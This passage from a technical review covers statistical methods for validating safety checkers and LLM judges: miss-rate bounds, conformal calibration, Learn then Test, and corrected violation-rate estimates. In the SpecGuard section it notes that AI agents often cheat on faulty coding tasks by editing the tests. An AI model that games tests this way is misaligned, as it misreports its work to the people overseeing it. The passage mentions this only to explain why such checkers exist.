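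The sampled violations must also resemble those the checker will face in use. The worst shortcut is to look for violations only among the cases the checker flagged, because the measured miss rate is then zero for any checker. User reports are also biased, though less severely, because they include only the violations that users notice. Difficult scenarios like those of Yang and Wang help find weaknesses, but the miss rate measured on them applies only to the mixture of rain, fog and glare that the testers chose.

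It is hard to guess whether testing on uniformly sampled states will overstate or understate a checker's accuracy. When Phan and colleagues switched from these to states the system was likely to visit, accuracy on the engine controller rose from 96.7% to 100%. On the cruise controller it fell from 99.95% to 99.14%, which means about seventeen times as many errors. They had also changed the mix of training data, so the new test states may not account for the whole difference.

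### Very rare failures

Some systems need failure rates so low that no feasible test can demonstrate them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. A failure-free test that supported the same rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long.

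Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. For one experimental program, the model predicted that reaching an acceptable rate would require removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise concluded that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

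Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But they note that the tester must also determine whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than running the program. For a harm classifier, a person may have to read each case. At one minute per label and a violation rate of 2%, establishing a bound of 0.1% on the miss rate takes about 2,500 hours of reading. A bound of one in a million would require 2.5 million hours.

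Testers can measure the violation rate and the miss rate separately and multiply them, but this saves work only if they can get violations from somewhere other than the system, such as a simulator. Those violations may differ from the ones in use. Suppose a system may release one violation per billion cases, and its unfiltered violation rate is known to be one in 10,000. The checker's miss rate then has to be at most one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 violations to show. At one violation per 10,000 cases, the system would have to run three billion cases to produce that many, the same number needed to test the filtered system directly.

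### The reply from conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations above use only test results. A Bayesian assessor can also use earlier evidence, such as formal analysis of the code or the record of similar systems. The assessor expresses this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it after testing. But the evidence rarely justifies one particular prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few probabilities that the evidence supports, then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with them could give.

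*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a formula for the worst-case probability that software will handle its next demands without failing. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a checker's miss rate is at most 0.01%, and makes no claim about how high it could be otherwise. In the worst case, the miss rate is 0.01% with 90% probability and 100% with 10% probability. Before any testing, the probability that the checker catches all of the next 1,000 violations is then 81%.

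After 3,000 violations without a miss, the formula gives 89%. The worst prior now places the other 10% of the probability at a miss rate of about 0.04%, which is low enough to have a fair chance of producing no misses in the test but high enough to noticeably raise the risk of a miss later. More testing cannot raise the figure above 90.5%, because the assessor's stated belief allows a miss rate of exactly 0.01%.

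The same test supports a Clopper-Pearson bound of about 0.1%. A checker with that miss rate would catch 1,000 violations in a row only 37% of the time. Most of the gap between 37% and 89% comes from the assessor's prior belief, so the result is only as reliable as the evidence for that belief. Such evidence is harder to find for a learned checker than for ordinary software, whose source code an engineer can analyse line by line.

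Conservative Bayesian methods can also account for doubt that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, taken from a British nuclear plant's protection system. With independent tests, 99% confidence in that target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If this probability is 1, all the tests have the same outcome, so a system slightly worse than the target has an almost 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

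Salako and Zhao gave a 5% prior probability to some positive correlation between test results, and another 5% to negative correlation. As failure-free tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence that the system met its target rose at first, then fell towards zero. If failures are independent, a long perfect run is unlikely for any system that sometimes fails, even a good one, but it remains likely if the tests are all alike. A long enough perfect run therefore becomes evidence that something is wrong with the tests. They suggest that the tests may be too easy, or that the procedure for judging the answers may overlook failures. The doubt about negative correlation made no visible difference.

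More tests of the same kind cannot remove this doubt, but testing on violations from other sources and using a second group of labellers might. Salako and Zhao also report preliminary results in which the problem largely disappears if the assessor can justify some probability that the software has no faults at all. An assessor might be able to justify this for a short program with a formal proof, but not for a classifier that has already missed ten violations in 200.

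## Setting the checker's threshold by conformal calibration

The previous section covered measuring the miss rate of a checker whose threshold was already fixed. With conformal calibration, developers first choose the miss rate they will accept and then use held-out violations to find a threshold that meets it. The checker must give every case a score, with higher scores for more suspicious cases.

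### The algorithm and its proof

Let ε be the highest acceptable miss rate. The developers then take four steps:

1. Score n held-out violations.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Flag every future case that scores at least as high as the k-th smallest of these scores.

With 199 violations in the calibration set and ε = 5%, k is 10. So the checker flags any case it rates at least as suspicious as the tenth least suspicious of them.

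If the next case is a violation and is exchangeable with the n calibration violations, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking. The checker misses the violation only if its score is below the k-th smallest calibration score, which puts it among the lowest k. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), which is at most ε because k is at most ε(n + 1). Ties can only reduce the number of misses, since the checker also flags scores equal to the threshold.

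The calculation works only if k is at least 1, so n must be at least 1/ε − 1, which is 19 violations for a miss rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer violations, the only safe rule of this kind is to flag everything.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied this method to warning systems for cars and robots. Their version breaks ties at random. They prove a slightly looser bound of ε + 1/(n + 1), so they lower ε in advance to compensate. They also show that flagging some cases at random doesn't remove the need for a minimum sample size. Any rule in the class they study, which uses only the ranking of the scores, has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − ε(n + 1). With nine violations and ε = 5%, such a rule would flag at least half of all acceptable cases.

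### Driver warnings and robot grasping

Luo and colleagues first tested a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. An existing network predicted how all the road users would move, and the predicted distance was the score. The true distance, taken from the recordings, determined whether the case was a violation. Trajectories from the same scene resemble each other, so the researchers used only one from each scene.

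One set of driving data, from Boston and Singapore, provided 50 to 70 violations for calibration, and another provided about 50. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the bound. The false-alarm rate on the Boston and Singapore data was generally well below 1%.

In a second test, a network predicted whether a robot gripper would pick up an object, and the system had to warn of failures. At ε = 5%, it missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. At ε = 10%, the figures were 10% and 4%. When the researchers replaced the network's predictions with random numbers, the system gave false alarms on 90–95% of successful grasps. The miss rate still stayed within the bound because the proof doesn't depend on how good the predictions are.

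The share of violations in the data doesn't matter either, because the algorithm ignores acceptable cases. Developers can therefore collect violations deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. The violations must still be of the same kind as those the checker will face. A planner that searches for plans the checker will pass, as in the earlier example, produces violations that are not exchangeable with the calibration set, so the bound fails.

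### Average and high-probability guarantees

The bound ε applies to the miss rate averaged over both the random choice of calibration violations and the random choice of the next violation. Once the developers have set the threshold, the checker has a fixed true miss rate, which may be higher than ε. If the violations are independent draws, n is 199, and the threshold is the tenth smallest score, then the true miss rate exceeds 5% for 46% of calibration sets and 7.8% for one in twenty.

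The driving experiments show a similar spread. Luo and colleagues report that, at ε = 4% on the second set of driving data, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0019 across the 100 splits. This is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target itself, although they regard the variance as low and conclude that the miss rates cluster around the target. Some of this spread comes from the small number of violations in each test set, so the true miss rates probably varied less.

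A developer who calibrates one system and then relies on it usually wants a nested guarantee instead: with 95% confidence over the calibration data, the miss rate is at most 5%. The algorithm stays the same but uses a smaller k. Let t be the score below which exactly 5% of all violations fall. Nobody knows t, but it is a fixed number, so the count of calibration violations that score below it follows a binomial distribution. The miss rate exceeds 5% only if the threshold is above t, and that happens only if fewer than k calibration violations score below t. The developers therefore choose the largest k for which

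P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ k − 1) ≤ 5%.

With n = 199 and ε = 5%, this probability is 2.7% for k = 5 and 6.4% for k = 6. The threshold is therefore the fifth smallest score instead of the tenth, and the average miss rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. In the bell-curve model from the first section, the lower threshold would raise the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 17%.

The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the same binomial sum. With the threshold at the fifth smallest score, the checker misses four of the 199 calibration violations, and the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 4.5%. The bound is valid even though the developers used the same data to set the threshold, because they fixed the threshold's rank in advance.

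The table compares the two guarantees for ε = 5%.

| Calibration violations | Rank for the average guarantee | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% | Rank for 95% confidence | Average miss rate at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1st | 38% | none | – |
| 59 | 3rd | 43% | 1st | 1.7% |
| 199 | 10th | 46% | 5th | 2.5% |
| 999 | 50th | 48% | 39th | 3.9% |

More calibration data brings the true miss rate closer to 5% and narrows the gap between the two ranks, so high confidence requires fewer extra false alarms. It does not make the average guarantee more likely to hold for a particular calibration set.

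With a 5% limit, 95% confidence requires at least 59 violations, about three times the 19 needed for the average guarantee. Luo and colleagues give a much larger requirement, on the order of 1/ε² violations for a limit of ε. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error that doesn't account for how little an estimated rate varies when the true rate is near zero. Their formula would require 600 violations for the same limit and confidence, even if the checker caught them all. With the exact binomial calculation, the minimum at 95% confidence is only about 3/ε.

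Luo and colleagues argue that the average guarantee is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. The chance that the warning fails in that collision is at most ε, averaged over the random draw of both the calibration set and the drive. They concede that the guarantee is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because failures in different cars may be correlated. Even if the drives are independent, a shared threshold causes some correlation, because an unlucky calibration set raises the miss rate of every car in the fleet.

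The average guarantee has weaker assumptions than the binomial calculation, which requires the calibration violations to be independent. It only requires each future violation to be exchangeable with the calibration set, and future violations can depend on one another, as they would if several came from the same drive. But developers need the high-probability version if they want to put the limit on m into a formula such as πm and add up the confidence errors.

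### Three related methods

*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026), a study of surgical videos, distinguishes calibration methods by which of these two guarantees they provide. The binomial rule above is the core of the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm (Tong et al., 2018). In Neyman-Pearson classification, developers keep the rate of one type of error below a chosen limit with high probability and minimize the other. The algorithm is called an "umbrella" because it works with any scoring model. Developers train the model on part of the data, then use held-out violations to choose the largest k that satisfies the binomial condition, since a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

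Learn then Test, a framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, also gives a high-probability guarantee. For each candidate threshold, developers test the hypothesis that the miss rate there is above ε. The p-value is the probability of seeing no more misses than calibration found if the miss rate were exactly ε. Testing many thresholds usually requires a correction for the number of tests. Developers can avoid this correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the one that flags the most cases, and stopping at the first one that fails. They can then certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

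With a single limit on the miss rate and 199 violations, Learn then Test again sets the threshold at the fifth smallest score. It is more useful when there are several requirements, such as limits on both misses and false alarms. If no threshold passes every test, the procedure returns none.

Conformal risk control extends the average guarantee to errors of different severity. Each missed violation gets a loss between 0 and 1, and the developers choose the highest threshold at which

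(total loss from missed calibration violations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next violation. If every miss counts as 1, the rule allows nine misses among 199 violations, so the threshold is again the tenth smallest score. If minor misses count as one half, the rule would allow four serious misses and ten minor ones. The guarantee limits the average loss, so it sets no separate limit on how often the checker misses serious violations.

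### Calibrating on successes or on failures

The ranking argument limits the error rate only for the class of cases in the calibration set. If developers calibrate on acceptable cases and flag only scores higher than nearly all of them, the same proof limits the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. In the bell-curve model, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the checker in the running example (Δ = 2.93) misses 10% of violations. A checker with Δ = 1 misses 74%, and one with random scores misses 95%.

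Many detectors of robot failure have only this kind of guarantee. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain. The researchers calibrate both thresholds on successful runs. Because an alarm requires both signals, the detector gives no more false alarms than either signal would alone, but it also misses at least as many failures.

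Römer and colleagues avoid failure data because producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because there are too many ways to fail for anyone to collect examples of them all. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) also calibrates only on correct demonstrations. It describes its false-alarm level as approximate because it uses the ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, without the correction for n + 1. The correction matters for small samples. With 20 calibration runs and a 5% target, omitting it means using the 19th smallest score instead of the 20th, which raises the average false-alarm rate from 4.8% to 9.5%.

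In simulation, the scarcity of failures is a weaker reason to calibrate only on successful runs. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their detector on both failed and successful runs but calibrated its threshold only on successful ones. In one of their experiments, the robot model succeeded only 51% of the time, so failures were plentiful. They could have reserved some failures for calibration and limited the miss rate instead.

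Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, calibrated on failures. Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known, and they need a warning early enough to abort. The researchers simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other. A flight counted as unsafe if sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the alert had to come at least a quarter of a second before that.

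The researchers drew random aircraft parameters and simulated flights until 50 became unsafe. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares it with states from the unsafe and safe flights. To calibrate it without a separate data set, they scored each unsafe flight against the other 49. For ε = 5%, k is ⌊0.05 × 51⌋ = 2, so the monitor alerts whenever a flight looks at least as dangerous as the unsafe flight that looked second least dangerous.

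Feldman and colleagues repeated this with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested the monitors on 500 others. The average miss rate stayed below ε for every ε they tried. A simpler score, based directly on the predicted sideways acceleration, raised fewer false alarms, but it only works when engineers can write down the limit. The bound applies to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's parameters are like another random draw from the simulator's range. All the tests so far were simulations using a linear flight model.

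Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, limit both kinds of error. They monitor vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Of 11 earlier methods in their comparison, six had a formal guarantee on false alarms and none had one on detecting failures. Their own detector reads the model's internal activations, and they set its threshold by Learn then Test with 90% confidence. An alarm that comes after the failure has begun counts as a miss. (Each run of the robot counts as one case here, and a later section explains how a single score can represent a whole run.)

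They calibrated the detector 14 times on a simulated benchmark, dividing the tasks differently each time. For false-alarm targets between 15% and 50%, Learn then Test returned no threshold in four to seven of the 14 runs. In the other runs, the limits on false alarms and early misses both held on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, where the guarantee doesn't apply, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of those runs and the early-miss limit in 57–90%.

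A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target on familiar tasks in only 57–71% of runs. This is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only the average across calibrations and allows the true rate to exceed the target in nearly half of them. Podolinsky and colleagues say that such methods can give a false sense of safety. Their comparison favours Learn then Test, because they judged it only on the runs where it found a threshold. The runs where it found none are still useful, because developers learn before deployment that the detector can't meet both limits. The miss rates depend on another model, Gemini, which labelled when each failure began in the videos.

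### Errors that an overall bound can hide

A limit on the overall miss rate allows a much higher rate in some cases. The pedestrian detector in the first section has a miss rate of 2% by day and 32% by night, yet it meets an overall limit of 5% if nine violations in ten happen by day.

Xiang and colleagues found this problem in a checker for gallbladder surgery. Before cutting, a surgeon should expose enough of the anatomy to be sure which structures lead into the gallbladder. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety. The checker takes a video of the surgery and either confirms that the surgeon has achieved this view or flags the video for more checking. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video. A violation is a video that most of its raters judged insufficient, and a miss is a violation that the checker confirms.

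Xiang and colleagues call an insufficient video disputed if one of the three experts judged its view sufficient. Of the 495 insufficient training videos, 135 were disputed. The researchers calibrated the checker by the standard conformal method, with a target error rate of ε = 10%, and tested it on 300 new videos. It falsely confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient ones (10.5%), close to the target. But it falsely confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos (20.5%), compared with 17 of the other 199 (8.5%). Because there were only 39 disputed videos, the 95% interval for their false confirmation rate is wide, from 9% to 37%. However, the researchers had fixed the test in advance, and the rate was also about 21% in the training data, which had more disputed videos.

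A good checker gives high scores to videos that most experts would accept, and it tends to score a disputed video, which one expert in three accepted, higher than one that no expert accepted. The conformal threshold allows a fixed share of insufficient videos to be falsely confirmed, and these are the ones with the highest scores. If the overall miss rate is held at 10% and disputed videos make up 27% of violations, reducing the miss rate on clear cases from 6% to 3% would raise it on disputed cases from 21% to 29%.

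Xiang and colleagues prove that, if panels are random draws from a larger pool, the rule that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos at a given overall miss rate also has the highest miss rate on disputed videos. They also argue that more accurate checkers should tend to do worse on disputed cases, but their evidence for this is weaker. Across 11 checkers, accuracy and errors on disputed cases had a rank correlation of 0.89, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, their less accurate checker made more errors on disputed cases (12 of 39), contrary to the predicted trend.

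Some of these errors may not be real, because a different panel might have agreed with the checker. Xiang and colleagues estimate, from a model of how experts vote, that the whole pool of experts would reject 56% of the disputed videos that a checker of similar accuracy confirms. If that estimate is right, most of the disputed errors are real, but a large minority result from which three experts were chosen.

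### Calibrating for each group

If the checker can tell which group a case belongs to, developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each group. A pedestrian detector could use one threshold by day and another at night. This doesn't work for disputed videos, because nobody in the operating theatre knows how a panel would vote. Xiang and colleagues instead calculate a threshold for each group and use the strictest one for all videos, so they need group labels only for the calibration data.

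The researchers tried this with both kinds of guarantee. Their "certified" rule uses Learn then Test, with 90% confidence, to limit false confirmations overall, among disputed videos, and within six groups defined by equipment vendor or country. It also limits confirmations that come before the view is visible. The table gives results from the training videos, always tested on videos that the researchers had held out. The last column is the share of sufficient videos that the checker confirmed without doing so too early.

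| Rule, with a 10% limit | Overall miss rate | Disputed videos | Clear cases | Sufficient videos confirmed on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 9.9% | 20.7% | 5.8% | 33.2% |
| High probability, overall only | 8.1% | 17.8% | 4.4% | 33.2% |
| Average guarantee for each group | 3.4% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 18.0% |
| Certified rule | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 10.7% |

Greater confidence in the overall limit made little difference to the disputed videos, because that limit applied to all videos together rather than to each group. Separate limits for each group removed most of the excess, but the checker then confirmed about half as many sufficient videos. The certified rule cut that number by another two-fifths, but it exceeded at least one of its limits in under 2% of simulated recalibrations, compared with 19–32% for the average guarantee.

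On the test videos, the certified rule falsely confirmed 2 of 39 disputed videos and 7 of 238 insufficient ones. The miss rate was 3%, but the rule confirmed only 15 videos in total, and the false omission rate, the share of confirmations that were wrong, was 47%. It was so much higher because insufficient videos were common and the checker passed very few of the sufficient ones. A surgeon who sees a confirmation needs to know the false omission rate. Xiang and colleagues tried to certify a 30% limit on it, but no threshold passed.

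Each group also needs enough violations of its own. At 90% confidence, certifying a miss rate of at most 10% requires at least 22 violations, 5% requires 45 and 1% requires 230. The 135 disputed training videos are therefore too few to certify a 1% limit, even if the checker caught them all. An average guarantee requires at least 9, 19 and 99 violations for the same three limits.

A single threshold for all groups needs no correction for the number of groups. It can break a limit only if it is too high for the group that needs the lowest threshold, and that group's own test limits the chance of this. Separate thresholds need a correction if all the limits must hold together. With ten groups, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, one shared threshold requires at least 59 violations per group, or 590 in total. Ten separate thresholds require at least 104 per group, because the union bound allows each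 threshold only a 0.5% chance of breaking its limit.

At a violation rate of 2%, developers would have to label about 29,500 random cases to find 590 violations, and more if some groups are rare. They can save work by seeking out violations in the rare groups, since a group's own limit doesn't depend on how common the group is. The overall limit depends on the mix of groups, so it requires a sample with the groups in their usual proportions.

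## Estimating true violations from an imperfect checker's verdicts

Conformal calibration limits how many violations a checker misses. Developers often also need to know what share of a system's outputs are violations. A checker can classify a million outputs with little effort, but the share it flags is not the violation rate, because false alarms raise it and misses lower it. Developers can correct the flag rate with error rates they measured beforehand, or by labelling a small random sample of the same outputs.

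### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let q be the share of outputs that the checker flags. The earlier identity for the flag rate can be rearranged as

q = f + π(1 − m − f).

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Unlike the bound β / (1 − m), it subtracts the false alarms, so it estimates π instead of giving an upper limit.

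*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a checker for faults in the coding tasks that people give to AI agents. A task is faulty if its description and its tests contradict each other, so that no program can satisfy both. Agents often cheat on such tasks, for example by editing the tests. SpecGuard uses language models to translate the description and the tests separately into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Lean then checks whether the two translations conflict. Because the proof covers only the translations, a proven conflict may not exist in the original task. In a manual audit of 60 proven conflicts, the translations were faithful in 52.

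To measure the error rates, the researchers took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and altered the tests to contradict the descriptions. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard flagged 57.0% of the altered tasks and 6.0% of the originals, so m is 43% and f is 6%. If it flags 10% of a new collection of tasks, the estimated share of faulty ones is

π = (0.10 − 0.06) / (0.57 − 0.06) ≈ 7.8%.

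At that rate, about 78 of 1,000 tasks are faulty. SpecGuard flags about 45 of the faulty tasks and 55 of the 922 sound ones, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

Biyani and Dvijotham also quote a miss rate of 8.1%, which would be the wrong number to use here because it counts only the faulty tasks that SpecGuard declared free of conflict. SpecGuard also did not flag another 34.9% of the faulty tasks, for which its result was inconclusive. With m = 8.1%, the formula would give 4.7% instead of 7.8%.

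The altered tests may also be easier or harder to catch than natural mistakes. SpecGuard flagged nine of 22 real conflicts from public code repositories, or 41% (95% interval: 21% to 64%). If 41% is the true detection rate in use, a flag rate of 10% implies that 11.5% of tasks are faulty.

### How precise the corrected rate is

All three inputs to the formula are estimates. Suppose q comes from N outputs, m from n₁ labelled violations and f from n₀ labelled acceptable cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the uncertainties with a standard approximation, which in the present notation is

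Var(π) ≈ [q(1 − q)/N + π²m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (1 − m − f)².

If SpecGuard's error rates are measured on 349 sound and 349 faulty tasks, and it then flags 10% of 1,000 new tasks, the estimated share of faulty tasks has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points and a 95% interval of 2.0% to 13.7%. About 59% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate f, 39% from the flag rate q and only 2% from the miss rate m. Most tasks are sound, so a small error in f considerably changes the expected number of false alarms. Running SpecGuard on a million new tasks would narrow the interval only to 3.3–12.4%.

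The table applies the same calculation to two other rules that Biyani and Dvijotham tested. One also flags inconclusive cases, and the other takes the majority of five answers from a language-model agent asked directly whether the task is faulty. The last column shows how many randomly chosen new tasks a person would have to check to get the same standard error without a checker.

| Flagging rule | Faulty tasks caught | False alarms | 1 − m − f | Standard error | Equivalent hand checks |
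|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, conflicts only | 57.0% | 6.0% | 0.51 | 3.0 points | 81 |
| SpecGuard, conflicts and inconclusive cases | about 92% | about 24% | 0.68 | 3.8 points | 51 |
| Language-model judge | 60.2% | 2.3% | 0.58 | 1.9 points | 198 |

Flagging inconclusive cases catches the most faulty tasks but gives the least precise estimate, because the extra false alarms matter more when faults are rare. An estimate from 81 hand checks would be as precise as one from 1,000 SpecGuard verdicts. SpecGuard could still be cheaper, at about $0.26 per task, because its users can reuse the published error rates if those rates hold for their own tasks.

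The denominator 1 − m − f is known as Youden's J. If m + f equals 1, the checker flags violations and acceptable cases equally often, so the flag rate contains no information about π. When m + f is just below 1, the formula magnifies small errors. An error of one percentage point in f moves the SpecGuard estimate by about 1.8 points with J at 0.51, but would move it by about 18 points if J were 0.05.

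The estimate is negative when q is below f and above 100% when q is above 1 − m. If SpecGuard flags 5% of tasks, the formula gives −2.0%. Lee and colleagues replace such values with 0% or 100%. Some tasks may still be faulty when the estimate is set to zero, because with 1,000 tasks the 95% interval reaches almost 4%. A value far outside 0–100% suggests that the error rates don't apply to the system. The formula gives about −12% in the earlier example, where a checker with a 10% false-alarm rate had a flag rate of 0.1%.

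### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that makes no assumptions about the model supplying the predictions. Developers label a random sample of n outputs from the system they are evaluating, count the checker's mistakes, and adjust the flag rate:

π ≈ q + (misses − false alarms) / n.

Suppose the checker in the running example flags 11.9% of a million outputs, and the labelled sample is the 10,000 cases in the table, with 10 misses and 980 false alarms. False alarms exceed misses by 970, or 9.7% of the sample, so the estimated violation rate is 11.9% − 9.7% = 2.2%.

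On average the result is right however bad the checker is, but its interval can be wider than one from the labels alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. *PPI++* therefore adds a weight λ:

π ≈ (share of violations in the sample) + λ(q − share flagged in the sample).

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the checker's verdicts. The best value is calculated from the data. In the example it is about 0.16, which gives an estimate of 2.03%, close to the 2% in the labelled sample.

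The next table gives each method's 95% margin of error for the running example, with 10,000 labelled outputs and unlimited checker verdicts.

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with m and f from the same labels | ±0.69 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.59 |
| Labels alone | ±0.27 |
| PPI++ | ±0.25 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for large samples, Rogan-Gladen is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the checker is perfect, and that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. Even so, a checker that catches 95% of violations saves only about 14% of the labels here, because its false-alarm rate is 10%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would save about 90%.

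Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used language models as judges and gave each method human labels for 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate had average widths of 0.76–0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, 0.35–0.44 with prediction-powered inference and 0.27–0.30 with PPI++. The usual formula gives a width of at most about 0.26 from that many labels alone, so using these judges does not seem to have reduced the number of labels needed. In five of the six combinations of judge and model pair, J was below 0.45, and in three it was 0.14.

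### Reusing error rates on another system

Unlike prediction-powered inference, Rogan-Gladen allows the violation rate to change. Suppose the same checker moves to a system with a violation rate of 20%, while m and f stay at 5% and 10%. It now flags 27% of outputs, and Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 20%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract 9.7 points again and give 17.3%, so it needs fresh labels for each new system. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, assuming that a judge's error rates on correct answers and on wrong answers stay the same across datasets.

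That assumption can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). With one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan-Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The PPI++ estimate put Gemma 15 points ahead, which was the right direction but about three times the true lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value.

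Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. On mathematics questions, this check found no clear difference. The two models were almost equally accurate there, yet using shared error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero. So the check can reveal when error rates should not be reused, but passing it does not make reuse safe. Measuring J for a new model also requires labeling that model's answers, which is much of the work that reusing error rates would avoid.

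### Certifying a limit on the failure rate

Safety testers often need to decide whether a failure rate is below some limit L. In the test mentioned earlier, Feng and colleagues calculate the flag rate expected if π were exactly L, which is f + (1 − m − f)L, and subtract 1.645 standard errors to allow for uncertainty in q, m and f. They certify the system only if the observed flag rate is below this threshold.

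When the share of faulty tasks is at the 10% limit, SpecGuard is expected to flag 11.1% of all tasks, with a standard error of 1.5 points. A collection of 1,000 tasks therefore passes only if SpecGuard flags at most 8.5% of them. The collection with a 10% flag rate would fail, although an estimated 7.8% of its tasks are faulty. A collection in which 5% of tasks are faulty would pass about half the time.

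If a system fails too often, the test is supposed to certify it at most 5% of the time. That 5% is approximate because the theorem of Feng and colleagues adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow, though they describe the guarantee as finite-sample. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, which is the usual case in safety work. Testers could instead compute exact binomial limits for q, m and f and combine them with the union bound. For SpecGuard at a 10% flag rate, this gives an upper limit of about 18% with 95% confidence, compared with 12.7% from the approximation.

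In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the test was better at recognising good systems than a test on the human labels alone, provided the judge was accurate. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their method shows how good a judge is, which helps testers choose one.

Several of the same researchers later tried to get more from small labelled samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates π, m and f together by maximum likelihood, but restricts m and f to 75% intervals calculated from the labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. But a 75% interval excludes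 the true rate about a quarter of the time, and the method accepts some bias in return for lower variance, so it suits a best estimate better than a safety limit.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* bounds a judge's overall error on one system's outputs. If the judge is wrong on at most a share e of outputs, the violation rate cannot exceed q + e, since each violation is either flagged or missed. This bound doesn't require separate estimates of m and f, but it is loose when false alarms are common. In the running example, it would be 11.7% + 9.9% = 21.6%, while the true rate is 2%.

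### When a judge saves human labels

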